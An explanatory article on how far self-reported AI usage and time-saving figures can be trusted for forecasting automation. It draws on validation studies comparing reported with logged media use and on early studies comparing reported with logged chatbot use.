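# How reliable self-reported AI usage figures are for forecasting automation

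## What are self-reported AI usage figures, and why do forecasters rely on them?

Self-reported AI usage figures are statistics based on people's own answers about whether they use AI, how often, for which tasks, and how much time they think it saves. Statistical offices, central banks, universities and AI companies collect them. Forecasters predicting when AI will take over a large part of human work treat these figures as evidence of how much it has already taken over.

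Three figures from 2026 show the range of self-reported measures. *AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 20,275 workers in the United States and found that 45% use AI for their work at least once a month. *AI saves workers three hours a week, according to the study* (Cyprus Mail, 2026) describes European Central Bank research in which euro-area workers who use AI reported that it saves them a median of three hours a week. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, surveyed 349 software engineers, academics and other technical workers between February and April, and the median respondent reported doing tasks three times as fast with AI as without it.

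These figures measure different things, and none can be converted into another. The 45% is a share of all workers and doesn't measure how much any of them uses AI. The three hours apply only to people who already use it. The factor of three measures speed on a particular set of tasks, not how much of the week those tasks fill. A median doesn't give the total hours saved either. In the survey by Lazer and colleagues, 9% of workers claim to save eight hours a week or more, and they account for over half of all the hours saved. A forecaster's estimate of the total therefore depends largely on a few people's very large claims.

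### Self-reports, telemetry and validation studies

A self-report is any figure that comes from asking people about their own behaviour or its effects. Telemetry, or logs, means the records that software makes automatically as people use it, such as messages sent, minutes active or code committed. Pew Research Center (2025), for example, received a list of every web address its respondents visited in a browser on a tracked device during March 2025, about 2.5 million visits in all. Such a list doesn't depend on respondents' memory, but it misses whatever they did on other devices.

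A validation study compares people's self-reports with logs of the same behaviour. Pew could have done this with its logs if it had also asked respondents to estimate how often they visited chatbot sites that month.

Some self-reports can't be checked against software logs because they estimate what would have happened under different circumstances. Most time-saving figures are of this kind. The survey described in the U.S. Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026) is typical. Respondents who had used AI at work in the past week estimated how many additional hours they would have needed without it. A quarter said less than an hour, and 31% said one to two hours.

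### From use to automation

According to The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption*, economists looking for AI's effect on productivity need to know how widely people adopt it, how intensively they use it and how much it improves output on individual tasks. Forecasters of automation have to estimate a longer series of steps, from adoption (the share of people or firms that use AI at all within a stated period) to work that no longer needs a person.

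| Link | What a survey can ask | What a log can record |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption | Do you use AI for your job? | Active accounts, usually for one product |
| Intensity of use | On how many days, and for how long? | Messages, sessions, active minutes |
| Tasks handed over | Which tasks do you use it for? | The content of requests, the code produced |
| Time saved | How many more hours would you have needed without it? | Only the time spent with AI |
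| Value of output | How much more valuable is your work? | Quantities of output, without their worth |
| Work that no longer needs a person | Nothing directly | Nothing directly |

The share of workers who use AI is much larger than the share of work hours it assists, and the share of hours it saves is smaller still. The Real-Time Population Survey, a quarterly online survey of Americans aged 18 to 64, measures all three, and The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* reports the results for the second quarter of 2026. In that quarter, 39.2% of employed adults had used generative AI for work in the past week, 6.3% of all work hours involved its help, and the time saved equaled 2.2% of work hours. If users work about as many hours as everyone else, AI helps the average user in roughly a sixth of their hours and saves them a little under 6% of their working time. Bick, Blandin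 and Deming's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings* obtains the 2.2% with the same kind of counterfactual question that the Census Bureau uses.

Average time savings hide large differences among users. *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026) found that working time fell by an average of 3.8% among people who had used generative AI in the previous week, or 1.4% across the whole workforce. About half of the users reported almost no change, a minority reported savings above 20%, and a few said they had lost time by using AI. Adoption can therefore rise without an increase in time saved, at least at first.

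Surveys also cover the tasks people use AI for, which link how intensively they use it to how much time they save. The St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) estimates that at least one in five workers uses AI in over 80% of occupations, and that the same is true for over 40% of job tasks. At least half of workers use it in 40% of occupations and for less than 3% of tasks. Using AI for part of a task is also very different from having it do the whole task.

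A large speed-up from AI can produce a much smaller gain in value. Speed uplift is how many times faster a given set of tasks is done with AI than without it, while value uplift is how many times more valuable a person's total work becomes. When METR asked about both, the same respondents reported a median speed uplift of 3x but a value uplift of only 1.4x to 2x, depending on the wording. METR attributes the gap to task substitution, a shift towards tasks that AI makes faster, including some that nobody would have done otherwise. Suppose an academic spends 10% of the week using AI to build a small website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand, and works at normal speed the rest of the time. The speed uplift is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 30 = 3.9, but the academic has gained only the website.

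Researchers who use logs instead of self-reports still have to estimate how long the work would have taken without AI. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, studied the public code repository of OpenAI's coding tool Codex. The repository shows exactly which changes engineers merged (added to the shared code) and when, but it doesn't show how long they would have taken without AI, so Epoch AI had three AI models, rather than the engineers, estimate that time.

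Neither surveys nor usage logs directly measure whether AI has replaced paid human work. The Real-Time Population Survey asks only employed people its questions about work, so a job that AI has taken over completely drops out of the data. A log of an AI agent running overnight records the agent's activity, but not whether a person would otherwise have been paid to do the work. Forecasters have to infer replacement from what surveys and logs do measure.

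### What forecasters do with the figures

Forecasters rely on self-reported figures partly for practical reasons. METR describes surveys as cheap, broad, easy to run inside the major AI companies, and useful for questions that would otherwise be intractable. Telemetry mostly belongs to the firms that sell or deploy the software. A survey can also cover every tool a person uses, while a log usually covers only one.

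Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, forecast in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* when a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than give up AI for coding. Their simple model starts with today's coding uplift, subtracts 1 to get the excess over unassisted work, and doubles that excess at a steady rate until uplift reaches the required level. Kokotajlo's central estimates are an uplift of 2x today, a doubling time of five months and a target of 20x. The excess must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months.

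The 2x is a compromise. Staff at the AI company Anthropic had reported 4x in an internal survey in April 2026, while Kokotajlo took 1.04x from a METR study as something like a lower bound. With the other two numbers held fixed, starting at 4x puts the target about 13 months away, and starting at 1.04x puts it about 44 months away, a difference of about two and a half years.

Lifland and colleagues accept that staff probably overestimate their uplift, but argue that the reported growth rate is still accurate unless the bias has been growing. That is true if staff inflate the excess over 1x by a constant factor, but if they inflate the whole uplift, a constant bias can make the reported trend too slow as well as the level too high. The uplift reported in Anthropic's surveys rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months, a twelvefold rise in the excess. If every answer was 1.2 times too high, the true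 figures were about 1.04x and 3.3x, and the excess rose more than fiftyfold.

The forecast has since changed for reasons other than a staff survey. In November, after METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they now expect AI able to replace human AI researchers in 2027, unless there is a deliberate slowdown. METR based its estimate on internal training metrics, benchmark scores and staff interviews, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

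METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) models how AI speeds up its own development. One input is *f*, the fraction of AI research tasks that AI can do. Because people work only on the remaining tasks, AI multiplies their effective labour by 1/(1 − *f*), a factor known as uplift. The model assumes that *f* was between 0.25 and 0.5 in January 2026, which means an uplift between 1.33x and 2x. Asking employees of AI companies about their uplift is one of three suggested ways to estimate *f* more precisely, along with controlled trials and transcripts of coding agents at work.

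The estimate of *f* depends heavily on whether a survey question asks about value or speed. Solving the formula for *f* gives 0.29 to 0.5 for METR's value uplift of 1.4x to 2x, which is within the assumed range, but 0.67 for the speed uplift of 3x, which is well above it. The effect on the forecast date is limited, though, because the model's output depends most on how fast automation rises with capability and how quickly software improvements get harder to find.

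Telemetry can supply the same input to a forecast. Kwa (2026), the researcher who built the METR model, started from Anthropic's count of merged code, which was eight times as high per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa inferred that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' effective output, assuming that a line of code is as good and as concise as it used to be. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* relies partly on opinion rather than observed use, because it draws on surveys in which AI researchers judge how much a future system would speed things up.

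The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) collects forecasts from 339 experts. One question asks what share of US work hours "will be estimated as assisted by generative AI" in a future round of the St. Louis Fed's study, or a similar one, so that estimate will settle the question. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports median forecasts for the end of 2030 of 18% among experts and 10% among the public. The experts' median for the end of 2025 was 4%, according to *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2030?*, a prediction market on the same question.

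The study estimates AI use from the Real-Time Population Survey rather than measuring hours directly. As the St. Louis Fed's *The Impact of Generative AI on Work Productivity* explains, respondents report how many days they used AI and roughly how long per day, in bands such as 15 to 59 minutes. Researchers combine these answers with hours worked to get lower and upper bounds on the share of work hours spent using AI, and LEAP takes the midpoint. The panellists saw a baseline of 2%, but a later version of the study put the range for late 2024 at 1.6% to 6.6%, with a midpoint of 4.1%. The revision changed the estimate, not workers' behaviour, yet it put AI use in late 2024 at the level experts had expected for the end of 2025. It also cut the rise implied by a forecast of 18% from ninefold to a little over fourfold.

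The forecast is still plausible given the latest figure of 6.3%. The share will reach about 23% by the end of 2030 if it keeps growing at the same percentage rate as in the past year and a half, or about 13% if it keeps adding the same number of percentage points each year.

Over-reporting does not in itself make a forecast on this question wrong, because forecasts are judged against the reported number. A panellist who learned from logs that workers report twice their actual hours should not change the forecast unless the exaggeration is likely to change. But over-reporting would mislead a reader who takes 18% as a prediction of actual hours.

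### How a figure can fail

Self-reported figures can have a mean bias, the amount by which they are too high or too low on average. This bias distorts estimates of levels, such as total hours saved or the starting point of a trend. In an early-2025 METR trial, developers overestimated AI's effect on their task times by an average of 40 percentage points.

Self-reports can also be right on average but too noisy to rank individuals. Random error, the scatter of individual reports around the truth, averages out in a sample of thousands but not in a small group. Bick, Blandin and Deming's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Work Hours Assisted* shows that scientists used AI for 3.2% of their work hours in the third quarter of 2025, then 6.1%, 12.7% and 10.1% in the next three quarters. Some of that rise may be real, but a fourfold jump in half a year followed by a fall looks more like noise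 from a small number of respondents.

A self-reported figure can also be accurate but measure something other than what the forecast needs. EIG (2026), a think tank, points out that some workers use specialised software with AI built in and do not know it. When these workers say they don't use AI, their answers accurately reflect knowing use but understate how far AI has spread. Similarly, METR's figure for speed uplift could be accurate and still be a poor measure of value.

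Researchers often summarize a validation study with a correlation, a number from −1 to 1 that shows how closely two sets of values rise and fall together. A high correlation does not prove that people report accurately. For example, five people who use AI for one to five hours a week might misreport their use in either of two ways.

| Person | True hours | Everyone doubles | Right on average, but scrambled |
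|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Ben | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Chloe | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| David | 4 | 8 | 1 |
| Ewa | 5 | 10 | 4 |
| Average | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| Correlation with true hours | | 1 | 0 |

When everyone reports double their true hours, the correlation between reported and true hours is perfect, but the reported average is 100% too high. To calculate the correlation, we measure how far each figure is from its column's average, relative to that column's spread, and compare the two columns. Doubling every report doubles both the distances and the spread, so the exaggeration cancels out. More generally, the correlation is exactly 1 whenever the reports equal a fixed amount plus a fixed positive multiple of the true hours. The scrambled reports have a correlation of zero and no mean bias, so they would work for estimating the group's total hours of AI use but not for identifying Ewa as the heaviest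 user.

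## How well do reports of screen time and media use match the logs?

Self-reported screen time matches the logs poorly. Reports separate heavy users from light ones only roughly, and a group's average report may be close to the logged average, twice as high, or well below it. Phones and social media have produced logs for much longer than chatbots have, so researchers have run dozens of studies comparing self-reports of their use with logs.

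### The pooled evidence

Parry, Davidson and colleagues (2021), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Discrepancies*, combined validation studies of phone, social media, game, computer and internet use. They registered their plan in advance, searched six databases and five journals, and publicly asked other researchers for unpublished data. Studies qualified if they were in English, dated from 2007 or later and did not target a clinical population. Reports of the amount of use also had to use the same measure as the log, so reported daily phone pickups could be compared only with logged daily pickups. The search produced 12,132 results, of which 47 qualified. These yielded 106 correlations between what people reported and what their devices or accounts logged.

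Sixty-six of the correlations compare reported with logged use, and their pooled value is 0.38, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.33 to 0.42. Squaring a correlation gives the proportion of the variation in one measure that a straight-line relationship with the other accounts for. Here it is 0.38² ≈ 0.14, so people's reports account for about 14% of the variation in their logged use. Someone whose reported use is one standard deviation above average will typically have logged use only 0.38 standard deviations above average.

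The other 40 correlations involve scales of problematic use, which are questionnaires about excessive or compulsive use. Researchers often treat the scores as a stand-in for the amount of use. The pooled correlation between these scores and the logs is only 0.25, which means they share about 6% of their variance.

Parry and colleagues also compared average reported use with average logged use. In 49 comparisons, the reported average came within 5% of the logged average only three times. It was too high in 23 cases and too low in 23. The median comparison had 159 people, and random error alone can easily move the average of a group that size by 5%, so 5% is a strict test. But Parry and colleagues estimate that more than 99% of the variation in the ratio of reported to logged use comes from real differences between studies rather than chance.

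The pooled ratio of reported to logged use is 1.21, with a confidence interval from 0.94 to 1.54, so it is unclear whether people generally report too much or too little. They seem to overreport durations (a ratio of 1.29) and underreport counts of things such as calls and logins (0.80), although the difference between these ratios falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

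Dividing a survey's figures by 1.21 to correct them would be a mistake, because the studies differ so widely that the ratio in a new one could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.4 to almost 4. Parry and colleagues tested whether the medium, the population, the type of question or the logging method explained the differences. They found no reliable explanation, partly because some of the groups contained very few studies.

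In one study in the collection, people exaggerated their use by similar proportions. The 45 participants reported an average of 73 minutes, about 18 times the logged average of 4 minutes. Yet the correlation between reported and logged use was 0.87, more than twice the pooled figure.

### How the question changes the answer

The wording of a question can change both the size and direction of the error. *How Well Do People Report Time Spent on Facebook?* (Ernala, Burke and colleagues, 2020) tested ten questions on 49,934 Facebook users in 15 countries and compared the answers with Facebook's server logs. Two of the four researchers worked for Facebook. Each participant answered one question, so each question got about 5,000 answers. The logs counted time while a person was clicking, scrolling, typing or navigating, and stopped after more than 30 seconds without any of these.

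Six of the questions asked for an amount of time or a number of visits.

| Question | Form of answer | Too low | Too high | Correlation with logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical hours a day | Number of hours | 11% | 89% | 0.29 |
| Minutes a day, past week | Number of minutes | 48% | 52% | 0.25 |
| Time a day, past week | Hours and minutes | 14% | 86% | 0.24 |
| Time a day, past week | Six time bands | 34% | 39% | 0.40 |
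| Times a day you check | Number of times | 64% | 35% | 0.27 |
| Times a day you visit | Five bands | 49% | 18% | 0.42 |

People who answered the first question reported an average of 4 hours a day but actually spent 1.3 hours. Only 5% gave an answer within 10% of the correct figure.

Even the answer box makes a large difference. The second and third questions are almost identical, except that one asks for minutes and the other has boxes for hours and minutes. Answers in minutes were wrong by 88 minutes on average, and nearly as many were too low as too high. With the two boxes, the average error was 256 minutes and most answers were too high. Ernala and colleagues suspect that the word "hours" leads people to assume they spend more than an hour a day. The correlation between answers and logs was about the same for both questions, so asking for minutes gives a better estimate of typical use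 but doesn't make heavy users easier to identify.

Multiple-choice questions produced the highest correlations with logged use. Time bands limit how wrong an answer can be. Without them, 77 respondents in the study claimed to use Facebook 24 hours a day. Still, only 27% of people picked the correct band out of six, compared with the 17% expected from random guessing. A fifth chose the top band, more than three hours, when only 6% belonged there. The time bands in the Real-Time Population Survey are therefore the better format, but they don't guarantee accurate answers.

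On the open-ended questions, errors were larger among younger people, women and those who used Facebook more. Respondents in Thailand and the Philippines had roughly twice the error of those in France, Australia and the United Kingdom. Multiple-choice questions removed most of these differences, but not those between countries. Together, these characteristics explained only 4% of the variation in error on questions with open or sliding answers, and 0.2% on multiple-choice questions. Reweighting a survey by age or sex would therefore do little to correct individual answers. Asking people how sure they are wouldn't help either, because confidence had almost no relationship with accuracy.

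Ernala and colleagues advise researchers to have participants look up their time in a tracking tool, such as the one built into their phone. Where that is impossible, they recommend the question with six time bands, adjusted to the population. They also advise against taking the reported minutes literally, and would use them only as a noisy measure of how a person's use compares with other people's. Their participants were unusually active, having spent 115% more time on Facebook in the previous month than a random sample of users.

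### Averages, individuals and trends

More recent studies, which used logs from people's own phones, show that the accuracy of self-reports depends on what one wants to know. In *Duration, frequency, and time distortion*, adolescents reported an average of 1.88 hours of phone use a day, and an app that ran for 45 days logged 1.89. In *Measuring Smartphone Use* (Wenz, Keusch and Bach, 2024), 1,204 smartphone users in Germany reported 229 minutes a day, but their logs showed 112. Older participants over-reported less. In *Feasibility of Measuring Screen Time, Activity, and Context Among Families With Preschoolers*, caregivers of young children erred in both directions, and the typical error was over two and a half hours a day on Android phones and nearly an hour and a half on iPhones.

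People can more easily report whether they do something than how long they spend on it. In the German study, 66% of participants said they used their phone for online banking, and the logs showed the same share. For email the shares were 83% and 81%. The two sources disagreed about online banking for 32% of individuals, but the overall shares matched because about as many people wrongly said yes as wrongly said no. This is encouraging for estimates of AI adoption, but less so for studies that compare users with non-users, since many people may be in the wrong group. Errors also don't always cancel out. Only 55% reported shopping on their phone, while the logs showed that 79% used shopping apps.

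Self-reports also match logs better when they cover a recent, definite period. Zhao, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Examining measurement discrepancies in adolescent screen media activity*, logged the phone use of 495 American adolescents for three weeks. Total logged use had a correlation of 0.45 with what the adolescents reported for those weeks, but only 0.18 with what they reported for the past 12 months. Besides errors of memory, the gap may reflect differences between those three weeks and the rest of the year. For social media alone, the three-week correlation was 0.64. Surveys that ask about AI use in the past week have the same advantage over those that ask about the past year.

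People who choose the same vague answer can differ widely in how much they use an app. Griffiths, Halliwell and colleagues (2026), in *Self‐Reported Versus Objectively Logged Social Media Use*, asked 103 TikTok users how often they had used the app in the past month, with options from "never" to "constantly", and compared the answers with the users' data files from TikTok. The answers correlated at 0.55 with the number of videos delivered, well above the pooled figure of Parry and colleagues. But one person who answered "sometimes" had received 99 videos and another 19,526. Such an answer can help rank people by use, but it doesn't give a forecaster a quantity to put in a model.

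People may be better at noticing changes in their own use than at comparing themselves with others. Griffiths and colleagues describe a study by Irmer and Schmiedek, whose participants rated each day how much they had used Instagram, TikTok and YouTube. The ratings' correlations with logged screen time ranged from 0.36 to 0.58 between people, and from 0.77 to 0.95 within the same person from day to day. People evidently understood "very much" differently from one another but applied their own standard consistently. Repeated surveys of the same people could therefore track a trend well even if the reported level of use is wrong. Surveys that ask about AI every few months are harder to answer accurately, because respondents have to judge a longer period and may change their standard between surveys.

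### Why people misjudge their own use

People usually answer questions about their media use by estimating from what they typically do, rather than by recalling each occasion and adding up the minutes. Parry and colleagues point out that memory is especially poor for frequent, everyday acts because they are hard to tell apart. Media use is also fragmented. *Identification, Impacts, and Opportunities of Three Common Measurement Considerations* (2023) describes digital experiences that last only seconds and cross from one app or medium to another. Many people also use several media at once, or check a phone while doing something else.

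People may overstate their time on Facebook and understate their visits because they forget short visits and assume the rest were as long as the ones they remember best. The average user in the study by Ernala and colleagues spent about 1.3 hours a day there over roughly 16 visits, or about five minutes per visit. Someone who forgets half of those visits and assumes the other eight lasted half an hour each would report 4 hours.

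Respondents also differ in what they count. Some include reading notifications, while others count only active scrolling. Someone who spends 30 minutes on Facebook on two days a week averages under 9 minutes a day, but may leave out the other five days and answer 30. Ernala and colleagues suggest this is one reason infrequent visitors made the largest errors on the multiple-choice question about visits.

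People tend to estimate in round numbers. The median report in the German study was exactly 180 minutes, compared with 85 in the logs. Rounding to the nearest hour needn't bias an average when people use something for many hours, since some round up and others down. It biases the average upward when most use is short, because someone who uses an app for 20 minutes a day knows the answer isn't zero, and the smallest whole number of hours left to report is one.

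Keeping a diary shortens the time over which people have to remember, but their reports are still inaccurate. In a six-week study of smartphone use, participants recorded their own app use while software logged it. They recorded at most 70% of the times they used an app, and less than 40% under some reporting schedules. They also significantly overestimated how long they had used the apps. They forgot to report without automatic reminders, and found frequent reporting a burden. Reporting also changed which apps they used and how they used them.

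Random error also tends to make light users over-report and heavy users under-report. In Zhao and colleagues' social media data, logged use averaged 1.64 hours a day over the three weeks and reported use averaged 1.63, with the same standard deviation. The correlation was 0.64, so if the relationship is a straight line, adolescents who logged 4 hours would report about 1.63 + 0.64 × (4 − 1.64) = 3.1 hours on average, and those who logged half an hour would report about 0.9. This pattern can arise without anyone hiding anything, because when two measures agree only in part, people who are extreme on one are usually less extreme on the other.

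Forecasters usually have the reports but not the logs, so they need to run the calculation in the other direction, from reports to logs. Adolescents who reported 4 hours would have logged only about 3.2. If claims about AI contain similar scatter, the people who make the largest ones have probably overstated them, even if the average is right. The savings in the survey by Lazer and colleagues are therefore probably less concentrated among a few workers than the answers suggest.

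### What is wrong with the logs

Some of the disagreement comes from errors in the logs. Ernala and colleagues mention an earlier study by Junco, in which 45 students reported 145 minutes of Facebook a day and monitoring software recorded 26. The software ran only on their laptops, so it missed their phone use. Facebook's server logs cover both, but the 30-second rule would leave out most of a long video watched without touching the screen. Other trackers overstate use by counting apps running in the background as active.

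Logs that cover only some devices can be badly misleading. The phones that Zhao and colleagues tracked recorded 0.52 hours of gaming a day, while the adolescents reported 2.48 hours for the same weeks. The correlation between logged and reported gaming time was close to zero. The adolescents said that only a third of their gaming took place on phones, compared with 94% of their social media use. The logged and reported averages for social media agreed almost perfectly, so the gaming gap probably comes mostly from consoles and computers that the researchers didn't track.

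Logs can also put activities in the wrong category. In the German study, 79% of participants said they browsed websites on their phones, but the logs showed only 15% doing so. That seems too low for a period of about seven weeks. Wenz and colleagues had to infer activities from the names of apps, which don't show, for example, that someone is reading news inside a social media app. They also note that participants could turn off the tracking, leave a second phone untracked or lend a phone to someone else.

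If the logs contain errors unrelated to those in the reports, the correlation between the two understates how accurate the reports are. It equals the reports' correlation with true use multiplied by the logs' correlation with true use. If logs have a correlation of 0.8 with true use, the pooled figure of 0.38 implies a correlation of 0.38 / 0.8 ≈ 0.48 for reports, and a shared variance of 23% instead of 14%. If logs were no better than reports, each would have a correlation of about 0.62 with true use. Even then, true use would explain less than half of the variation in reports.

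Cernat, Keusch and colleagues (2024), in *Estimating Measurement Quality in Digital Trace Data and Surveys*, avoided treating either source as the truth. They asked about five phone activities in two survey waves a week apart, and varied the answer format so that each person met two of three. From the logs they took both the number of uses and their duration. Their model splits each measurement into three parts:

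measurement = behaviour + effect of the method + random error

Only about 35% of the variation reflected behaviour. Logs generally did better than survey questions, but they did worse for text messaging. Logged duration did best. Asking people to rate frequency on a seven-point scale worked better than asking for hours and minutes.

The 35% figure is pessimistic because the model assumes that questions and logs measure the same thing. When Cernat and colleagues analysed each source separately, the estimated quality was much higher. People's answers may reflect how much they feel they use their phones, which is related to actual use but not identical to it. The model also can't detect mean bias, so it doesn't contradict the finding of Wenz and colleagues that reported time was about double logged time. Both teams used the same German panel and survey, so their results aren't independent.

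Logs are difficult to get, and the people who provide them may be unusual. About 30% of the invited German panel members agreed to tracking. Zhao and colleagues started with 4,754 adolescents, of whom 1,483 agreed to install the app, and only the 495 with Android phones produced usable logs. Inaccurate survey answers from a representative sample may give a better national estimate than precise logs from a self-selected group.

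Johannes, Nguyen and colleagues, in *Objective, Subjective, and Accurate Reporting of Social Media Use*, add that it is unclear how much the inaccuracy of self-reports harms the conclusions researchers draw from them. Logs also can't answer some questions. *Studying Behavioral Addiction by Combining Surveys and Digital Traces* (2025) used TikTok logs to measure the amount of use but needed surveys to find out how users felt about it. Parry and colleagues accept that logs have errors but still expect them to be more reliable than self-reports of the same behaviour. The evidence supports this for the duration of use on a device that the log fully covers, but not where much of the activity happens elsewhere or where the software has to infer what the person was doing.

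### Which of this applies to AI use

Regular AI use resembles phone use in that people often turn to a chatbot for a minute or two during another task, many times a day and on more than one device. Hours of AI use should therefore be about as hard to estimate as hours of phone use, and light users may be especially likely to round up. For people who use several AI products, the log of any one product leaves out their use of the others, just as phone logs leave out gaming on other devices.

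Other features should make AI use easier to report. Someone who uses a chatbot has to think of a request and type or say it, which is more memorable than glancing at a phone. That should help most with questions about adoption, except where AI is built into other software and people don't notice it. Chatbots also usually keep a conversation history, so a survey could ask people to check theirs before answering, much as Ernala and colleagues recommend for screen time.

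Time spent with AI is harder to define than time spent on Facebook. A worker may spend one minute writing a request, ten minutes reading the answer and an hour revising the resulting document. A coding agent may work for three hours while its user is in a meeting. Two people with identical habits could reasonably report very different amounts of time, and no one could tell from a log of active minutes which was right. AI habits are also changing faster than most people's phone habits, which makes a typical week harder to identify.

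The validation studies on media use tested reports of what people had done. None had participants estimate how long a task would have taken without a phone, so the studies' error rates can't be applied to estimates of the time AI saves.

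## Do people report their AI use more accurately?

People probably don't report their AI use much more accurately, though few studies have checked. They report fairly well whether they used AI on a specific recent occasion. They are worse at reporting how much they use it, and worse still at reporting what they use it for. Most of the evidence comes from students or from people who take online surveys for money. Several of the studies compare one group's answers with another group's logs, so they can't show how accurately any individual reports.

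### Whether people used AI

The cleanest test is part of an experiment on learning. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. They randomly chose which students could use AI. Those students had a ChatGPT account open on their computers, and the researchers could later check whether anyone had typed a prompt into it. About a week later, the researchers used an exit survey to ask all the students which AI tools they had used in that session.

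Permission to use AI raised the share of students using it by 65.9 percentage points according to the account logs, and by 60.9 points, or about 92% of the logged effect, according to the students' own answers. The survey covered every AI tool and the logs covered only the account provided, so the true shortfall may be slightly larger.

These are group totals, so some individual errors may have cancelled out. Accurate reporting was also unusually easy, because students had to remember only one session from the week before, and the rules openly allowed AI in it. A survey of workers about the past week covers many more occasions, but a regular user needs to remember using AI on only one of them to answer correctly. Occasional users, who may have typed one question on a busy day, are more likely to answer incorrectly.

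*A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) covers an even shorter period. Its researchers asked people at the end of an online survey whether they had used AI to fill it in, and promised that the answer wouldn't affect their pay. On Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, 38.8% said yes. The researchers suspect that some people there clicked an answer without reading the question, but a check for copying and pasting had already flagged 89.5% of those who said yes. On Prolific, a site that recruits paid research participants, everyone said no.

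A yes-or-no question is much harder to answer accurately when it covers several years. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, asked Prolific workers whether they had ever used AI to help complete a study on the site, and 11% said yes. They also obtained the ChatGPT histories and Prolific records of 408 workers who used ChatGPT at least weekly. Of these workers, 68% had at least one chat that took place during a study and supplied part of an answer.

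The difference between the two groups explains only part of this gap. About 63% of the people surveyed said they used ChatGPT at least weekly. If 68% of those weekly users had used it on a study and nobody else had, the total would be 0.63 × 0.68 ≈ 43% of the people surveyed, about four times the reported share.

Sehgal and colleagues found little sign that people were hiding their AI use. They asked 504 of their 2,500 respondents directly and gave the rest a list experiment, in which people see several statements and say only how many are true. Only some of the lists include the statement about using AI, so the difference in average counts gives the share of people for whom that statement is true. The list experiment's estimate was 14%, which is not significantly higher than the 11% from the direct question.

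Forgetting is a more plausible explanation. The 408 workers had completed an average of about 1,750 studies each, and AI assistance appeared in only 1% of them. Twenty-one workers accounted for 64% of the assisted studies, while the other 387 averaged six or seven assisted studies each over more than three years of records. Someone who asked ChatGPT about a single question two years ago may not remember it, or may not count it as help. The 68% may also be too high, because an AI model judged whether each chat had helped with a study, and one wrong label among a worker's many studies is enough to count a non-user as a user.

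These problems are another reason to prefer surveys that ask about the past week, such as the Real-Time Population Survey.

### How much people use it

The most direct evidence on the amount of use is a study of browser histories by Emily McKinley and colleagues, which Dolan (2025) describes in *Most people rarely use AI*. 499 students at two institutions and 455 members of the public shared up to 90 days of their Google Chrome history. AI sites made up an average of 1% of the students' visits and 0.44% of the public's. The public sample also reported how often they used AI, and their answers had a correlation of 0.329 with their browser records, which means the answers account for about 11% of the variation in recorded use.

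This is close to the pooled correlation of 0.38 for phones, social media and other digital media. In a sample of 455, random error alone gives a 95% confidence interval from about 0.24 to 0.41. The study therefore gives no good reason to think people report their AI use more or less accurately than their other media use.

The small percentages of visits are easy to misread. The two groups made more than 14 million visits, or at least 160 per person per day. At that rate, 0.44% comes to about five visits to AI sites a week. The typical person probably made fewer, because a few heavy users raised the average. Visits also don't measure time. Half an hour in one chat may count as a single visit, just like a glance at the weather forecast.

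Browser records also miss a lot of AI use. The records here covered only Chrome, so they left out other browsers and mobile apps. AI built into other software, such as a writing assistant in a word processor, doesn't show up as a visit to an AI site either. Someone who uses ChatGPT mainly on a phone and reports it accurately will therefore appear to exaggerate.

Such gaps make the answers look less accurate than they are. If the browser records correlated at 0.7 with true use, for example, the correction used for phone logs would raise the answers' correlation with true use to 0.47, which is still too low to identify heavy users reliably.

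Group averages may be more accurate. *Reported vs. Logged ChatGPT Use* (Voncken, 2025), a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, compared survey answers from 24 people with 24 donated ChatGPT histories. To protect privacy, Voncken compared them only as groups and didn't link anyone's answers to their history. Sessions per typical day and session length were similar in both groups. The survey group reported about 2.5 more sessions a week than the histories showed, with a 95% confidence interval from 0 to 4.

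Voncken concludes that people recall how much they use AI acceptably well. But with only 24 people in each group, the comparison could easily miss a substantial mean bias, and it can't show whether heavy users know they are heavy users. The result is therefore compatible with McKinley's weak correlation.

### What people use it for

People are least accurate about the purposes of their AI use. In *LLMs as Oracles*, Cheng, Lam and colleagues (2026) studied how people ask chatbots personal questions, such as whether to quit a job. They sorted the requests by which of eight roles the chatbot was asked to play. In four roles, the chatbot supplies the answer by interpreting a situation, passing judgment, making a decision or writing a personal message. In the other four, it helps users find their own answer by suggesting several interpretations, setting out considerations, listing options or editing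 a draft.

The 52 participants first ranked the eight roles by how often they used them. They then uploaded their ChatGPT or Claude histories, about 140,000 messages in all, and an AI model assigned the messages to roles. Only 12 participants had correctly named their most frequent role, compared with the six or seven expected from random guessing.

That test is strict because a person's top two roles may be almost tied, but many of the errors were much larger. When participants placed one of the four helping roles among their top three, it was actually among their bottom three 40% of the time. As a group, they ranked asking for a decision third, although it was the most common role in the logs. They ranked asking for the considerations on each side second, but it was second to last in the logs. In general, they underestimated how often they asked AI what to think or do.

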